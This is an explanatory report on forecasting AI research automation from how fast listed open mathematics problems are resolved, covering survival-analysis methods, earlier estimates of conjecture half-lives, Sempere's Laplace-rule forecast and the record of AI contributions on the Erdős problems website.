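# Forecasting research automation from how fast listed open problems are solved

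## What a resolution rate is and what it is meant to forecast

An open problem in mathematics is a precise question that nobody has answered. A catalogue is a published list of open problems kept by a person, a community or an institute. David Hilbert presented twenty-three problems in 1900, Steve Smale listed eighteen for the next century in 1998, and the Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven in 2000 and offered a million dollars for each. Other catalogues are working documents. Ben Green has circulated and revised a list of about a hundred problems since 2018, and Thomas Bloom runs a website that tracks more than 1,200 questions posed by Paul Erdős. A proof or disproof counts as a resolution only if it settles the listed problem as its author meant it, so an answer that exploits a mistake in the wording does not count.

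Since late 2025, AI systems have been resolving entries in these catalogues at a growing pace. One such success is an "existence proof", a phrase from *About FrontierMath*, a page by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. It shows that AI can contribute to research mathematics, but not how often. We might learn more from the rate at which AI resolves these problems. Settling an open problem is research in at least the narrow sense that nobody knew the answer beforehand. The idea is that if AI clears the lists faster and faster, research automation may be near, meaning that AI would do the work of research with little human help, from choosing questions to checking results. The older catalogues suit this purpose because their authors chose the questions for mathematical interest, not to test machines.

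In METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), a note from a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush used the rate of solving problems from five catalogues as a "crude metric" of progress in mathematics. By August 2026, AI had helped to settle three entries that year: the Jacobian conjecture from Smale's list, one problem from Green's, and half of another of Green's. METR called this weak evidence of acceleration. The note also quotes, as an extreme view, the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki, who expected more than a thousand proved conjectures a month and an answer to nearly every current question by the end of 2026. A count of solutions alone cannot settle a disagreement that wide. It has to be divided by something, and people use two quite different denominators.

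### Two rates with one name

One choice is to divide by waiting time. A problem-year is one problem staying open for one year, and

resolution rate per problem-year = number of resolutions ÷ total years that all the listed problems have waited.

Green's list gives a feel for the size of the number. METR scored 101 entries and found 13 with resolutions dated from 2019 to 2025. Had every entry been on the list for all seven years, together they would have waited roughly 660 problem-years, which makes the rate about 2 percent a year. (Green revises the list, so the true figure will differ somewhat.)

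The other choice is to divide by what somebody tried:

resolution rate per problem attempted = number of problems resolved ÷ number of problems attempted.

The denominator of this fraction has to include the failures. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports such a rate for five AI models, each of which got one attempt at each of 68 Erdős problems, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68, or 3 percent, and the other four models resolved none.

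A rate per problem-year measures time but not effort. A problem that everyone ignores for a decade adds ten years to the total, as much as one that fifty people work on throughout. A rate per problem attempted reflects at least some of the effort, but not the time. The practical difficulty is that waiting times are often public, while failed attempts mostly are not. Anyone can try an AI system on an Erdős problem without reporting a failure, and Epoch AI points out that the companies behind the most impressive results have disclosed little about how they got them.

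### Hazard rates, half-lives and problems still open

The methods for analyzing how long problems stay open come from insurance, engineering and medicine, where they are used to study the time until a death or a breakdown. The basic quantity is the hazard rate, which here is the chance per year that a problem still open at a given moment gets resolved. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook from the US standards institute, compares the hazard rate to a speedometer reading, since it describes one instant and may change in the next. The survival curve S(t) is the fraction of problems still open t years after being posed.

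If the hazard rate is a constant λ, everything else follows from it, as NIST's *Exponential* sets out:

S(t) = e^(−λt), average wait = 1/λ, half-life = ln 2/λ ≈ 0.693/λ.

The half-life is the time it takes for half the problems on a list to be solved. At a hazard rate of 1 percent a year, the half-life is 69 years and the average wait is 100 years. The average is longer because a few problems take a very long time to solve. In *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, Bergal estimates a half-life of about 100 years for well-known conjectures, which corresponds to a hazard rate of 0.7 percent a year. These conversions assume a constant hazard rate, which is a strong assumption because it implies that a problem open for eighty years is as likely to be solved next year as one posed last year.

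Most catalogues contain many problems that nobody has resolved, so their final waiting times are unknown, or "censored" in statistical terms. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) explains the standard way to handle data on cancer patients who are still alive when a study ends, which is to count each as having survived at least that long. Open problems can be counted the same way. Five invented problems, observed up to January 2026, show what difference this makes.

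| Problem | Posed | Resolved | Years of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1976 | 1986 | 10 |
| B | 2006 | open | at least 20 |
| C | 1986 | 2016 | 30 |
| D | 1986 | open | at least 40 |
| E | 1976 | open | at least 50 |

The resolution rate is best estimated by counting the years spent waiting on every problem, including the unresolved ones. Two resolutions in 150 problem-years give a rate of 2/150, or 1.3 percent a year, which implies an average wait of 75 years and a half-life of 52. According to NIST, total time divided by total events is the best estimate of the average wait under a constant hazard rate, whether or not some of the observations are censored. Averaging only the resolved problems, which took 10 and 30 years, would give 20 years because it leaves out the three hardest problems.

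The survival curve can be estimated without assuming a constant hazard rate. The usual method, the Kaplan-Meier estimate, starts at 1 and, at each resolution, multiplies by the fraction of at-risk problems that remain unresolved. At 10 years, five problems are at risk and one is resolved, so the curve drops to 4/5, or 0.80. B leaves the calculation at 20 years because its status after that is unknown. At 30 years, three problems remain and one is resolved, so the curve drops to 0.80 × 2/3, about 0.53, and stays there. Because the curve never reaches one half, the half-life of 52 years lies just beyond the data and depends on the assumption that the hazard rate stays constant.

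The estimate also rests on two events. NIST supplies factors for turning such an estimate into a range. With two events, the 90 percent range for the average wait is 24 to 422 years. Small catalogues give estimates about this imprecise, which is one reason three AI-assisted resolutions in a year can be exciting but are weak evidence of a trend.

Suppose an AI system tries B, D and E once each in the middle of 2026 and resolves only B. Its resolution rate per problem attempted is one in three. The rate per problem-year over the whole history rises only from 1.3 to 2.0 percent, because it also counts the fifty years when only humans worked on the problems. Over 2026 alone, the three problems were open for a total of 2.5 problem-years and one was resolved, which gives a rate of 40 percent a year and a half-life of under two years. All these figures are calculated correctly. The last responds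 most to the new result but is also the most misleading, because it gives D and E even odds of being resolved within two years when the system has just failed on both. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, model this pattern, in which a new AI system quickly solves the problems it can and then progress slows.

Clark and colleagues stress that censored cases must have the same prospects as those that remain under observation. A catalogue meets this condition when observation simply stops on some date. It may fail to meet it when the keeper deletes entries that turn out to be easy or badly posed, because deletion is then related to difficulty.

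### What goes into a yearly count

Newspapers and social media usually report neither rate. They report how many problems AI solved this year, and that number is roughly a product of four things:

yearly count ≈ problems tried × attempts per problem × chance that an attempt succeeds × share of successes that someone notices and checks.

Only the chance that an attempt succeeds measures what the AI can do, and even that depends on which problems people give it. Suppose people try 100 problems twice each, 1 percent of attempts succeed, and half of the successes become known. The count is one. The next year, they try 200 problems four times each with the same AI, and every success becomes known. The count rises to eight without any gain in capability.

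A problem can be resolved only once, so for k independent attempts with success chance p, the middle two terms should strictly be 1 − (1 − p)^k. The difference hardly matters for small p, but the assumption of independence matters more. When Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra further and costlier attempts at the same 68 problems, the number resolved at least once rose from two to five, while spending rose from roughly $20,000 to over $220,000. More effort alone can therefore raise the count. But the model resolved one problem in all six of its attempts and failed every time on most of the others, so retrying raises the count much less than the formula predicts.

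Solutions are noticed slowly and unevenly. Bloom warns visitors, in a passage that METR quotes, that the dates on his site record when he changed a problem's status, and that the solution may be weeks, months or decades older. A keeper who works through a backlog can therefore produce a surge in recorded solutions even when problems are not being solved any faster.

Lean, a programming language in which people or AI systems write mathematical proofs that a computer can verify, is the important development for checking solutions. The Lean language reference describes a small core program, the kernel, that only checks proofs. Larger and more error-prone tools help to construct a proof, but the kernel must check their output, so a bug in one of them does not cause a false proof to be accepted. A person must still check that the Lean statement of the problem matches the question the mathematician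 had in mind. Lean also makes each attempt harder. An OpenAI model's proof resolving the Erdős unit distance conjecture ran to 18 pages of ordinary mathematical prose, and Epoch AI reports that the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the argument relied on a deep theorem that Lean's library lacked. A test that accepts only Lean proofs therefore almost never counts a false solution, but it misses some real ones.

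Contamination occurs when a solution, or most of one, is in the material a model trained on or could look up, and it inflates the chance of success. It can affect even problems listed as open, because a catalogue marks a problem open when its keeper knows of no solution, and one may exist in an old journal. An AI system that finds it has helped the keeper but has not shown that it can do new mathematics. Contamination also grows with time, since later models may train on solutions that earlier ones found. Epoch AI cut its test systems off from the internet and plans to drop, for each future model, the problems whose solutions appeared before the model's training data ends. In a project called First Proof, which Silicon Reckoner's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* describes, a group of mathematicians instead posed ten questions whose solutions they had found but not yet published.

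### What a leading indicator has to do

A leading indicator is a measure that moves before the thing it is used to forecast. Economists have used such measures for decades. In *OECD System of Composite Leading Indicators*, Gyomai and Guidetti (2012) want a series that turns six to nine months ahead of the business cycle on average, with a lead time that varies little from one cycle to the next. They also want an economic reason for the link, since a past correlation is not enough, and they distrust a series that signals downturns that never come or misses real ones.

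A resolution rate should move before research automation does, but research automation has no agreed series to compare it against, as the OECD has with GDP, so the length of any lead can't be measured. It is easier to explain why the two might be linked, since hard open problems, like much research, require long chains of reasoning and ideas that are not in the literature. But the questions in a catalogue have already been chosen, and METR observes that fields where a single number can measure progress tend to be those where answers are easy to check. The rate could therefore rise because of abilities that cover only part of a researcher's job.

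The economists' experience is most useful for understanding false alarms. *What do EWIs tell us?* (2018), a Bank for International Settlements (BIS) note on early warning indicators for banking crises, counts a warning as false if no crisis follows within three years. A signal that comes five or six years ahead therefore fails even if the danger was real, so a forecaster should fix the window before looking at the data. BIS also separates how often warnings precede crises from how often crises follow warnings, which are easily confused. One of its thresholds gave warning of at least two thirds of past crises, but as a rule of thumb a crisis followed a warning only about half the time. Similarly, even if a burst of solved problems were certain to precede research automation, it could still be poor evidence that automation is coming. BIS could estimate its odds because many countries have had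 many crises. Research automation offers no such sample, so a forecast has to rely almost entirely on the reason for expecting solved problems to signal it.

A signal is hard to interpret while it is still emerging, as the public record of August 2026 shows. METR found that the discovery of software vulnerabilities had accelerated sharply and the discovery of mathematical results had accelerated somewhat. Improvements to algorithms, the series closest to AI research, showed no clear change. Mathematics may have been leading, with algorithms to follow, or its rise may have had little to do with AI research. METR also suggests that AI companies may have been finding better algorithms and keeping them secret, in which case the public series would stay flat even if the forecast were right.

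## Conjectures listed on Wikipedia: how long proofs took before AI

Any claim that AI has sped up the solving of open problems depends on knowing how quickly people solved them without it. Most attempts to estimate that rate start from Wikipedia's long lists of conjectures, which are statements that mathematicians suspect are true but have not proved. The linked articles usually give the year a conjecture was posed and, if it has been resolved, the year of the resolution. Those dates are enough to estimate how long conjectures stayed open before AI, though the estimates are less reliable than the number of entries suggests.

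### A half-life of about a century

The figure of 100 years comes from AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI. In 2014 its researchers collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and recorded when each was posed and resolved. In 2020 they marked any whose status had changed, and Bergal published the result that April. The write-up gives no sample size, and the conjectures are listed in a linked spreadsheet.

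AI Impacts drew a Kaplan-Meier curve and fitted an exponential to it. The best fit had a half-life of 117 years (a hazard rate of 0.6 percent a year), which AI Impacts rounds to "about 100 years" in its summary. The fit excludes the last point on the curve, at 750 years, where the estimated share of open conjectures falls to zero. A Kaplan-Meier curve falls to zero whenever the longest wait in the data ends in a resolution, but an exponential never reaches zero.

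Bergal warns that the data cover only conjectures that people remember. An old conjecture may be easier to remember if somebody eventually proved it, which would make the half-life look too short. But a conjecture can become famous because nobody could prove it for a century, which would make the half-life look too long. Recently solved conjectures are probably over-represented too. Nobody knows which of these effects is largest. The final hundred years of the curve also rest on few data points, so the close fit there means little.

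The study's purpose was similar to this report's. AI Impacts hoped that if open theoretical problems in AI resemble those in mathematics, the time mathematicians need to solve theirs could serve as a starting guess for the time AI researchers will need.

### New Scientist's odds on P versus NP

In December 2010, before AI Impacts tried this, *New Scientist* published a forecast for P versus NP, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Its writers, Arbesman and Courtland, worked out the distribution of how long 18 solved mathematical problems had stayed open, and put the chance of a resolution by 2024 at roughly 50 percent.

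Hisano and Sornette (2012) recount readers' objections in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*. One reader complained that the sample contained only solved problems, which makes the typical wait look too short. A later letter to the magazine disputed the assumption that the future will resemble the past. There are far more mathematicians now, and they have computers, the internet and more theorems to build on, so waiting times from the eighteenth century may be a poor guide to those in the twenty-first.

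Hisano and Sornette took both complaints seriously and repeated the exercise with more data. They started with about 160 conjectures on Wikipedia and dropped 16 whose dates they could not establish. Mathematicians had resolved 60 of the remaining 144 by January 2012, leaving 84 open. Hisano and Sornette recorded the time from statement to proof or disproof for each resolved conjecture, and the age of each open one.

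### Why growth in mathematics hides the waiting times

The number of new conjectures in Hisano and Sornette's data grew by about 2 percent a year, which triples it every 55 years. World population, which they used as a rough stand-in for the number of mathematicians, grew at a similar rate over the same period.

This growth distorts the waiting times because a conjecture can show a 100-year wait only if somebody posed it at least 100 years ago. At 2 percent growth, only e^(−2), or 14 percent, of all conjectures are that old, and half are younger than 35 years. Long waits are therefore rare in the data even if they are common in reality. If f(τ) is the true distribution of waiting times and a is the growth rate, the waits of resolved conjectures follow

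observed distribution ∝ f(τ) × e^(−aτ).

Suppose the true hazard rate is a constant 1 percent a year, so the average wait is 100 years. With a = 0.02, the distribution of observed waits decays at 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.03, or 3 percent a year, and their average is 33 years. Averaging the waits for solved problems would therefore underestimate the true average by a factor of three, even if every date were correct. *New Scientist*'s sample of 18 was subject to this distortion.

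By the same formula, the observed distribution must fall by at least 2 percent a year, however slowly the true distribution f(τ) falls. After some data cleaning, the curves for resolved and open conjectures both lay almost on this limit, apart from the four longest waits. Many different versions of f(τ) would produce curves close to the limit, so the true distribution is hard to recover from the data.

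The cleaning was necessary because the list is incomplete. In the raw data, the curve for open conjectures lay above the limit, which should be impossible if growth is steady and nothing is missing. Hisano and Sornette concluded that Wikipedia lacked many conjectures with waits of a few years to a few decades. That is plausible, since a conjecture proved after six years rarely becomes famous enough for an encyclopedia. They therefore removed every wait shorter than 20 years, which left 42 resolved and 80 open conjectures.

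They then simulated lists of conjectures, with the number of new conjectures per year growing at 2 percent a year and waiting times drawn from one of four families of distributions. They tuned each family to match both the curves and the ratio of 42 to 80. They chose the exponential because it was the simplest; it did slightly better than some of the others, but not significantly. Its hazard rate was 1 percent a year, for a half-life of 69 years.

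A short calculation gives nearly the same answer and shows what it depends on. When both the growth rate and the hazard rate are constant, the ratio of resolved to open conjectures settles at λ/a. Hence

λ ≈ 0.02 × 42/80 = 0.0105.

If the true growth rate were 1.5 percent, the hazard rate would be 0.8 percent, not far from AI Impacts' figure. The gap between half-lives of 69 and 117 years is therefore no larger than the uncertainty about how fast people pose conjectures.

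Hisano and Sornette wrote in their abstract that the data do not allow a "meaningful conclusion" about the true distribution. They concluded only that they "cannot really reject" a constant rate of 1 percent. About half a dozen resolved conjectures departed noticeably from even their best model. The journal version was retitled *Challenges to the Assessment of Time-to-Proof of Mathematical Conjectures* (2013).

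They nevertheless offered a best guess for P versus NP, a 41 percent chance of resolution by 2024, and called *New Scientist*'s 50 percent optimistic but of the right order. The 41 percent equals 1 − e^(−0.53), the chance that a conjecture posed in 1971, when Stephen Cook stated P versus NP precisely, would be resolved within 53 years at a rate of 1 percent a year. But by 2012 the problem had already gone unresolved for 41 of those years. Under a constant hazard rate, the chance of resolution depends only on the remaining 12 years, which gives 1 − e^(−0.12), or 11 percent. Growth in the number of mathematicians might raise this somewhat, though probably not to 41 percent. P versus NP is still open in December 2026, but one unresolved problem is weak evidence about which forecast was better, since an event with a 50 percent chance fails to happen half the time.

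The steady 1 percent rate may reflect a steady supply of attention more than anything about the problems. In this dataset, the number of conjectures grew about as fast as the assumed number of mathematicians, so the number of mathematicians per conjecture stayed roughly level. AI systems can add a great deal of attention without adding conjectures to the list, which is another reason to be careful about assuming a constant rate.

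### Laplace's rule and 206 unsolved problems

The studies so far looked backward, but in November 2022 the forecaster Nuño Sempere made predictions that could be checked later. For *Math conjectures and their probabilities of survival*, Sempere (2022) built a dataset of 206 problems, with approximate dates, from Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems as of 1 November. He left out the section on combinatorial games, many conjectures about primes, and problems without a substantial article. Where two problems were equivalent, he kept the older one.

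Sempere describes the method in *An in-progress experiment to test how Laplace's rule of succession performs in practice*. Laplace's rule estimates the chance of an event from how often it has happened before. After S successes in T trials, the chance of success on the next trial is (S + 1)/(T + 2). The rule follows if every possible value of the underlying chance is equally likely before any trials. Sempere treated each calendar year as one trial. A problem that has been open for n years has had n trials and no successes, so the rule gives it a 1/(n + 2) chance of being resolved in the next year.

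To get the chance over several years, it is easiest to calculate the chance that the problem stays open. It survives the first year with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). If it does, it is a year older and survives the second with probability (n + 2)/(n + 3), and so on. Multiplying over m years, every numerator except the first cancels with the denominator before it:

chance of staying open = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1),

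chance of resolution within m years = m/(n + m + 1).

The formula agrees with the program in Sempere's *Calculating the Laplace probability for unsolved mathematical conjectures*, which adds up the chances for each year. The program's test case is a conjecture from 1970, over the three years from 2022, so n = 52 and m = 3. The yearly chances are 1.85, 1.78 and 1.72 percent, which sum to 5.36 percent before rounding. The formula gives 3/56, which is also 5.36 percent.

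For a problem that has been open for 100 years, the chance of resolution within five years is 5/106, or 4.7 percent. A constant half-life of 100 years gives 1 − 2^(−0.05), or 3.4 percent. The two methods differ much more for young problems. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was 163 years old in 2022, so its chance of resolution by 2027 was 5/169, or 3.0 percent, by the first method.

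| Age of the problem | Chance within five years, Laplace's rule | Chance within five years, 100-year half-life |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 31% | 3.4% |
| 50 years | 8.9% | 3.4% |
| 100 years | 4.7% | 3.4% |
| 163 years (Riemann hypothesis) | 3.0% | 3.4% |

Under Laplace's rule, a long wait is evidence that a problem is hard, but under a constant half-life the wait makes no difference. Lipton (2019) noticed the same conflict in *Predicting When P=NP is Resolved*, a post written with Ken Regan that compares the 1 percent rate with the Doomsday argument. That argument treats the moment when you hear of something as a random point in its lifetime. There is a 75 percent chance that the moment falls in the first three quarters, in which case the time remaining is at least a third of the time already passed. So a conjecture that is 87 years old should have a 75 percent chance of lasting 29 more.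 At 1 percent a year, its chance is slightly lower, 0.99^29 or 74.7 percent, and the gap widens for older conjectures. Lipton and Regan could not say which approach was wrong, but noted that the constant rate was at least supported by data.

Laplace's rule agrees with the Doomsday argument. If m is a third of n, the chance that a problem stays open is very close to n/(n + n/3), or 75 percent. Sempere's forecast therefore tests this whole way of reasoning about old problems.

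To estimate the totals, Sempere ran 10,000 simulations, each randomly marking all 206 problems as solved or unsolved according to their Laplace probabilities. The next table compares his results with predictions from the two constant rates for the same problems.

| Period from November 2022 | Average resolved, Laplace's rule | Sempere's 90% range | Sempere's 98% range | At 1% a year | At a 100-year half-life |
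|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 10.7 | 6 to 16 | 4 to 18 | 6.1 | 4.2 |
| 5 years | 17.2 | 11 to 24 | 9 to 27 | 10.0 | 7.0 |
| 10 years | 31.2 | 23 to 40 | 20 to 43 | 19.6 | 13.8 |

Laplace's rule predicts more than twice as many resolutions as the 100-year half-life does, mostly because it gives younger problems a higher chance of being resolved. The average chance across the dataset is 8.3 percent over five years, the same as the rule gives a problem that has been open for about 54 years.

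Sempere said he would check the totals after three, five and ten years, and would trust the rule less if a total fell outside the 99 percent range. In that case he would try to fix it by adding "pseudo-counts", or imaginary past trials, to the real ones. An adjustment like this seems sensible from the start, because without it the rule gives a new conjecture a 50 percent chance of being resolved in its first year.

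### Objections from readers

The first objection was that Laplace's rule is defined in terms of trials, so applying it to a stretch of time requires choosing whether a trial lasts a year, a month or a day. Epoch AI's *A time invariant version of Laplace's rule* calls this a fatal problem for that use, because the choice is arbitrary and changes the answer.

Sempere replied that the length of a trial changes the answer very little for old problems. A conjecture that has been open for 20 years has a 1/22, or 4.5 percent, chance of being resolved in the next year if trials are yearly. If trials are monthly, 240 have failed, and the chance over the next 12 months is about 4.8 percent. The reader, who had thought that all the conjectures were new, then withdrew the objection. It would have been decisive for new conjectures, because one posed today has a 50 percent chance of being resolved within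 a year with yearly trials and a 92 percent chance with monthly trials. As trials get shorter, the formula approaches m/(n + m), where n is the conjecture's age and m is the length of the forecast period. This formula gives the same result in any unit of time, but it gives a conjecture of age zero a 100 percent chance of immediate resolution.

Another reader argued that the conjectures' outcomes are linked. If mathematics as a whole speeds up or slows down, many of them shift together, so the experiment is more like one draw from a range of possible rates than 206 separate draws. Sempere agreed but still expected to learn something. The objection affects his ranges more than his averages. The program draws each conjecture's outcome independently, so if the outcomes are linked, the true ranges are wider than 6 to 16 or 11 to 24, though nobody could have said in 2022 how much wider.

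Readers also doubted that the rule's success here would carry over to other subjects. It would do badly at predicting human lifespans, for example, because old people are more likely to die next year than young ones. Sempere conceded that he had come to like the rule less because it ignores the inner structure of whatever it predicts. But he valued it for being simple and perhaps harder to get badly wrong than a detailed model.

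One reader pointed him to the AI Impacts data, which would allow a test on past conjectures without the wait. He found no conjecture in it that was resolved between 2014 and 2020, and rightly thought this odd. If AI Impacts had about as many open conjectures as Hisano and Sornette's 84, and the half-life were 100 years, there would be only a 3 percent chance that none were resolved in six years. The 2020 update may well have missed some resolutions, in which case the true half-life is shorter than the published one.

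### The score after four years

The three-year period ended in November 2025, and the five-year period runs until November 2027. The table below lists problems resolved since November 2022 that were probably in Sempere's dataset, judging by Wikipedia's list and his rules for excluding entries. Anthropic makes the Claude AI models, and OpenAI makes the GPT models.

| Problem | Resolved | By whom | AI help |
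|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein problem (is there a single tile that covers the plane but never in a repeating pattern?) | 2023 | Smith, Myers, Kaplan and Goodman-Strauss | none |
| Telescope conjecture | 2023 | Burklund, Hahn, Levy and Schlank | none |
| McKay conjecture | 2024 | Cabanes and Späth | none |
| Jacobian conjecture (false in three or more dimensions) | 2026 | Alpöge | Claude Fable 5 |
| Invariant subspace problem | 2026 | Anthropic | an internal Claude model |
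| Sendov's conjecture | 2026 | Mazur | GPT-5.6 Pro |
| Crouzeix's conjecture | 2026 | Jin | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Petersen-coloring conjecture | 2026 | a user called NeuralReformist | not stated |
| Kakeya conjecture | 2026 | Wang and Zahl in three dimensions (2025), OpenAI in all | OpenAI's models |
| Riemann hypothesis | 2026 | Alpöge | Claude |

By November 2025 the count was three. Laplace's rule had predicted about eleven, with a 98 percent range of 4 to 18. One or two missing resolutions would bring the total back inside that range, but it would still be low. For the rule to predict only three, a typical problem on the list would have to be about 200 years old. Sempere would need about 150 pseudo-counts per problem to get that prediction.

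The constant rates fit the record better than Laplace's rule did. People resolved three problems in about 615 problem-years, a rate of 0.5 percent a year. Because there were so few resolutions, the 90 percent range is wide, from 0.1 to 1.3 percent. It includes Hisano and Sornette's 1 percent and AI Impacts' 0.7 percent, but not the 1.7 percent implied by Laplace's rule. The century-scale half-life therefore described human progress fairly well over these three years, and the younger problems were much harder than Laplace's rule implies.

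Seven conjectures were then resolved in eleven months of 2026, at least six of them with AI help. Since November 2025 the rate has been about 3 percent a year. The total of ten is just short of the 11 to 24 that Sempere predicted for five years, and eleven months of that period remain. His forecast may well come out right, but if it does, it will be because AI arrived in the fourth year, and the total alone in November 2027 would not look unusual. The yearly counts are therefore much more useful as a warning than whether the total lands in the range.

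The resolutions of 2026 also support the objection that the listed problems are not independent. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed from a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which Wikipedia lists as a separate problem. The disproof of the Jacobian conjecture also settled the general case of the closely related Dixmier conjecture. The table counts each pair once. Versions of one model, GPT-5.6, helped with both Sendov's and Crouzeix's conjectures. When one new tool can resolve several entries within months, treating the 206 problems as independent trials is a poor approximation.

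The score depends on which borderline cases count. Wikipedia gives a 2025 date for Eremenko's conjecture, which is about how certain functions behave when applied repeatedly. But the disproof had circulated as a preprint since 2021, and Sempere's rule excludes anything solved by November 2022. Guilfoyle and Klingenberg's 2025 proof of the Carathéodory conjecture covers only sufficiently smooth surfaces. An OpenAI model resolved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, but Wikipedia's entry is about how many unit distances are possible, which is still an open question. Counting all three would raise the total to 13. Talagrand's convexity conjecture, which three mathematicians settled in 2026 with GPT-5.5 Pro, has no Wikipedia article of its own, so Sempere would have filtered it out.

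Wikipedia is also slow to record solutions. In December 2026 it still lists the telescope conjecture, the McKay conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture in higher dimensions as unsolved. Anyone who scored the forecast from the page alone would miss two of the three human resolutions, making the three-year total look even worse. Official lists can be even slower to update. MathWorld notes that the Clay Mathematics Institute still lists the Riemann hypothesis as "Active".

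The opposite error is also possible, because editors sometimes add a conjecture only after someone resolves it. Wikipedia's section on recently resolved problems has about three entries for each year from 2015 to 2025 and about a dozen for 2026. Some of these were probably never on the unsolved list, so we can't calculate a resolution rate from the section. But the counts suggest that the jump in 2026 was not due to which problems Sempere happened to include.

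Prediction market traders expected less. Manifold's *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?* uses another Wikipedia list, as it stood in August 2025. In April 2026, its traders put the chance that AI would solve even one of the 129 before 2027 at 29 percent. They had more evidence than Sempere did in 2022, including several months of AI systems resolving less famous problems.

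## The Erdős problems website: counting solutions as they come in

Famous conjectures are solved so rarely that a change of pace on Wikipedia's list takes years to show. Thomas Bloom's website lists about six times as many problems as Sempere's dataset, most of them much less famous, and publicly records when each one changed status. By 2026 the site had become an informal benchmark for AI in mathematics.

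Paul Erdős (1913–1996) was a Hungarian mathematician who travelled from colleague to colleague, posing problems wherever he went. He offered prizes for many of them, from $10 to several thousand. The problems were scattered across more than a thousand papers, and Bloom, who now works at the University of Manchester, struggled to track which ones people had solved. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, he began collecting them in early 2023 for his own use and put a couple of hundred online, thinking perhaps nobody else would look. He hoped modern methods would settle the obscure questions and leave "a core of interesting, difficult problems".

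The catalogue depends heavily on Bloom's judgment. He calls his rule for including a problem personal and subjective. Where Erdős was ambiguous, Bloom chooses the most sensible reading. The label "open" often means little more than that a mathematician searched the internet and found no solution.

### Open and solved problems since 2024

The site shows only current totals, so past counts have to come from people who recorded them. The earliest dated count is in a MetaFilter post, *You won't remember all my Erdős problems* by escabeche (2024). The only figure for August 2025 is a rough one from the blog of Terence Tao, a Fields medalist at UCLA. The post, *A crowdsourced project to link up erdosproblems.com to the OEIS*, mentions nearly a thousand problems, about a third of them solved. The record is much better from September 2025, because Tao and other volunteers keep a public file of every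 problem's status. Willems compares successive versions of that file in *Erdős problems in the AI era*.

| Date | Problems listed | Solved | Open | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 April 2024 | 589 | 159 | 430 | 27% |
| September 2025 | 992 | 352 | 640 | 35% |
| Early 2026 | 1,179 | 488 | 691 | 41% |
| August 2026 | 1,217 | 565 | 652 | 46% |
| 17 October 2026 | 1,221 | 576 | 645 | 47% |

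The early 2026 row comes from an undated page of the Rényi Institute in Budapest. Its total of 1,179 matches a total that a magazine printed in February 2026.

Sources define "open" differently. A discussion in the Lean community (2026) put the number of open problems at 685 on 2 February, counting those with any of three status labels in the file. In the October file, Willems also counts 20 problems that those labels leave out. Eight of these are "decidable", meaning that a finite computation would settle them, though it may be far too long to run. For the other twelve, mathematicians have shown that the usual axioms of set theory cannot prove the statement, cannot disprove it, or can do neither. Differences of about 20 between two counts therefore mean very little.

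Only the changes from open to solved in this record can serve as a resolution rate. Between September 2025 and October 2026, the volunteers marked problems as solved 177 times and reversed six of those decisions. The number of open problems still rose by five, because Bloom's list gained 176 new open problems over the same period. The share solved is also misleading, because 54 problems were already solved when they joined the list.

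### The rate before AI

Quanta Magazine reported that 111 problems changed from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025, or between five and six a month. If the list had about 530 open problems on average, that period amounts to roughly 880 problem-years, which gives a resolution rate of about 13 percent a year.

This is more than ten times the rate for Wikipedia's conjectures. Part of the difference is real, since many Erdős problems are easier and had never received much attention. But some of the 111 were old solutions that somebody had only just found or checked, and nobody has published how many. If two thirds were old, the rate of new solutions would be about 4 percent a year.

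The period is also not entirely free of AI. Epoch AI notes that people saw the problems as a possible test for AI in early 2025, though the effort grew dramatically only towards the end of that year. The period is still the fairest baseline for this list, because the same person kept the same kind of record before and after AI arrived.

### October 2025: ten problems and ten old papers

The pace jumped in October 2025, when the volunteers recorded 28 status changes to "solved". Much of this came from a new way of searching the literature. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* describes how the method began. Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, was browsing the site and thought that problem 339 looked too easy to be open. He asked ChatGPT, which gave him a reference to a published solution. He and Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at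 OpenAI, then used ChatGPT to find solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another eleven.

OpenAI executives announced that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems. Bloom called this a "dramatic misrepresentation" because the model had retrieved existing solutions rather than producing its own, according to Roborhythms' *OpenAI Cracked an 80 Year Erdos Conjecture in May 2026*.

The searches were still useful, because a proof can go unnoticed for decades in a paper that never mentions Erdős, and ordinary search engines are bad at finding it. Google's Gemini, for example, found that an offhand remark in a 1981 paper had settled problem 1089. But an observer who mistook the October jump for a burst of new mathematics would have raised a false alarm.

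Scientific American reported that by February 2026 AI tools had helped move about 100 problems into the solved column, mostly through literature search. In at least two cases, a model had constructed an original proof with little human input. The public file shows fewer changes to solved, with 80 from October through January and eight in February, even counting any made without AI. Problems that were already solved when they were added to the list may explain the difference. Either way, AI contributed to most of the changes on the site within four months, but very little of that was new mathematics.

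### How Tao's wiki classes AI contributions

Tao started a wiki page, *AI contributions to Erdős problems*, whose main categories separate contributions by what the AI did. The site's count of solutions doesn't show this distinction.

| Kind of contribution | What the AI did | Usual effect on the site's count |
|---|---|---|
| New solution | Wrote a proof, and nobody has found an earlier one | One more solved |
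| Solution later found in the literature | Wrote a proof, but a published one turned up afterwards | One more solved |
| Literature search | Found a published proof that the site had missed | One more solved |
| Formal proof | Wrote a proof in Lean, often of a result already known | None, if the problem was already solved |
| Joint work | Supplied ideas, calculations or steps to a mathematician | One more solved, if the result is complete |

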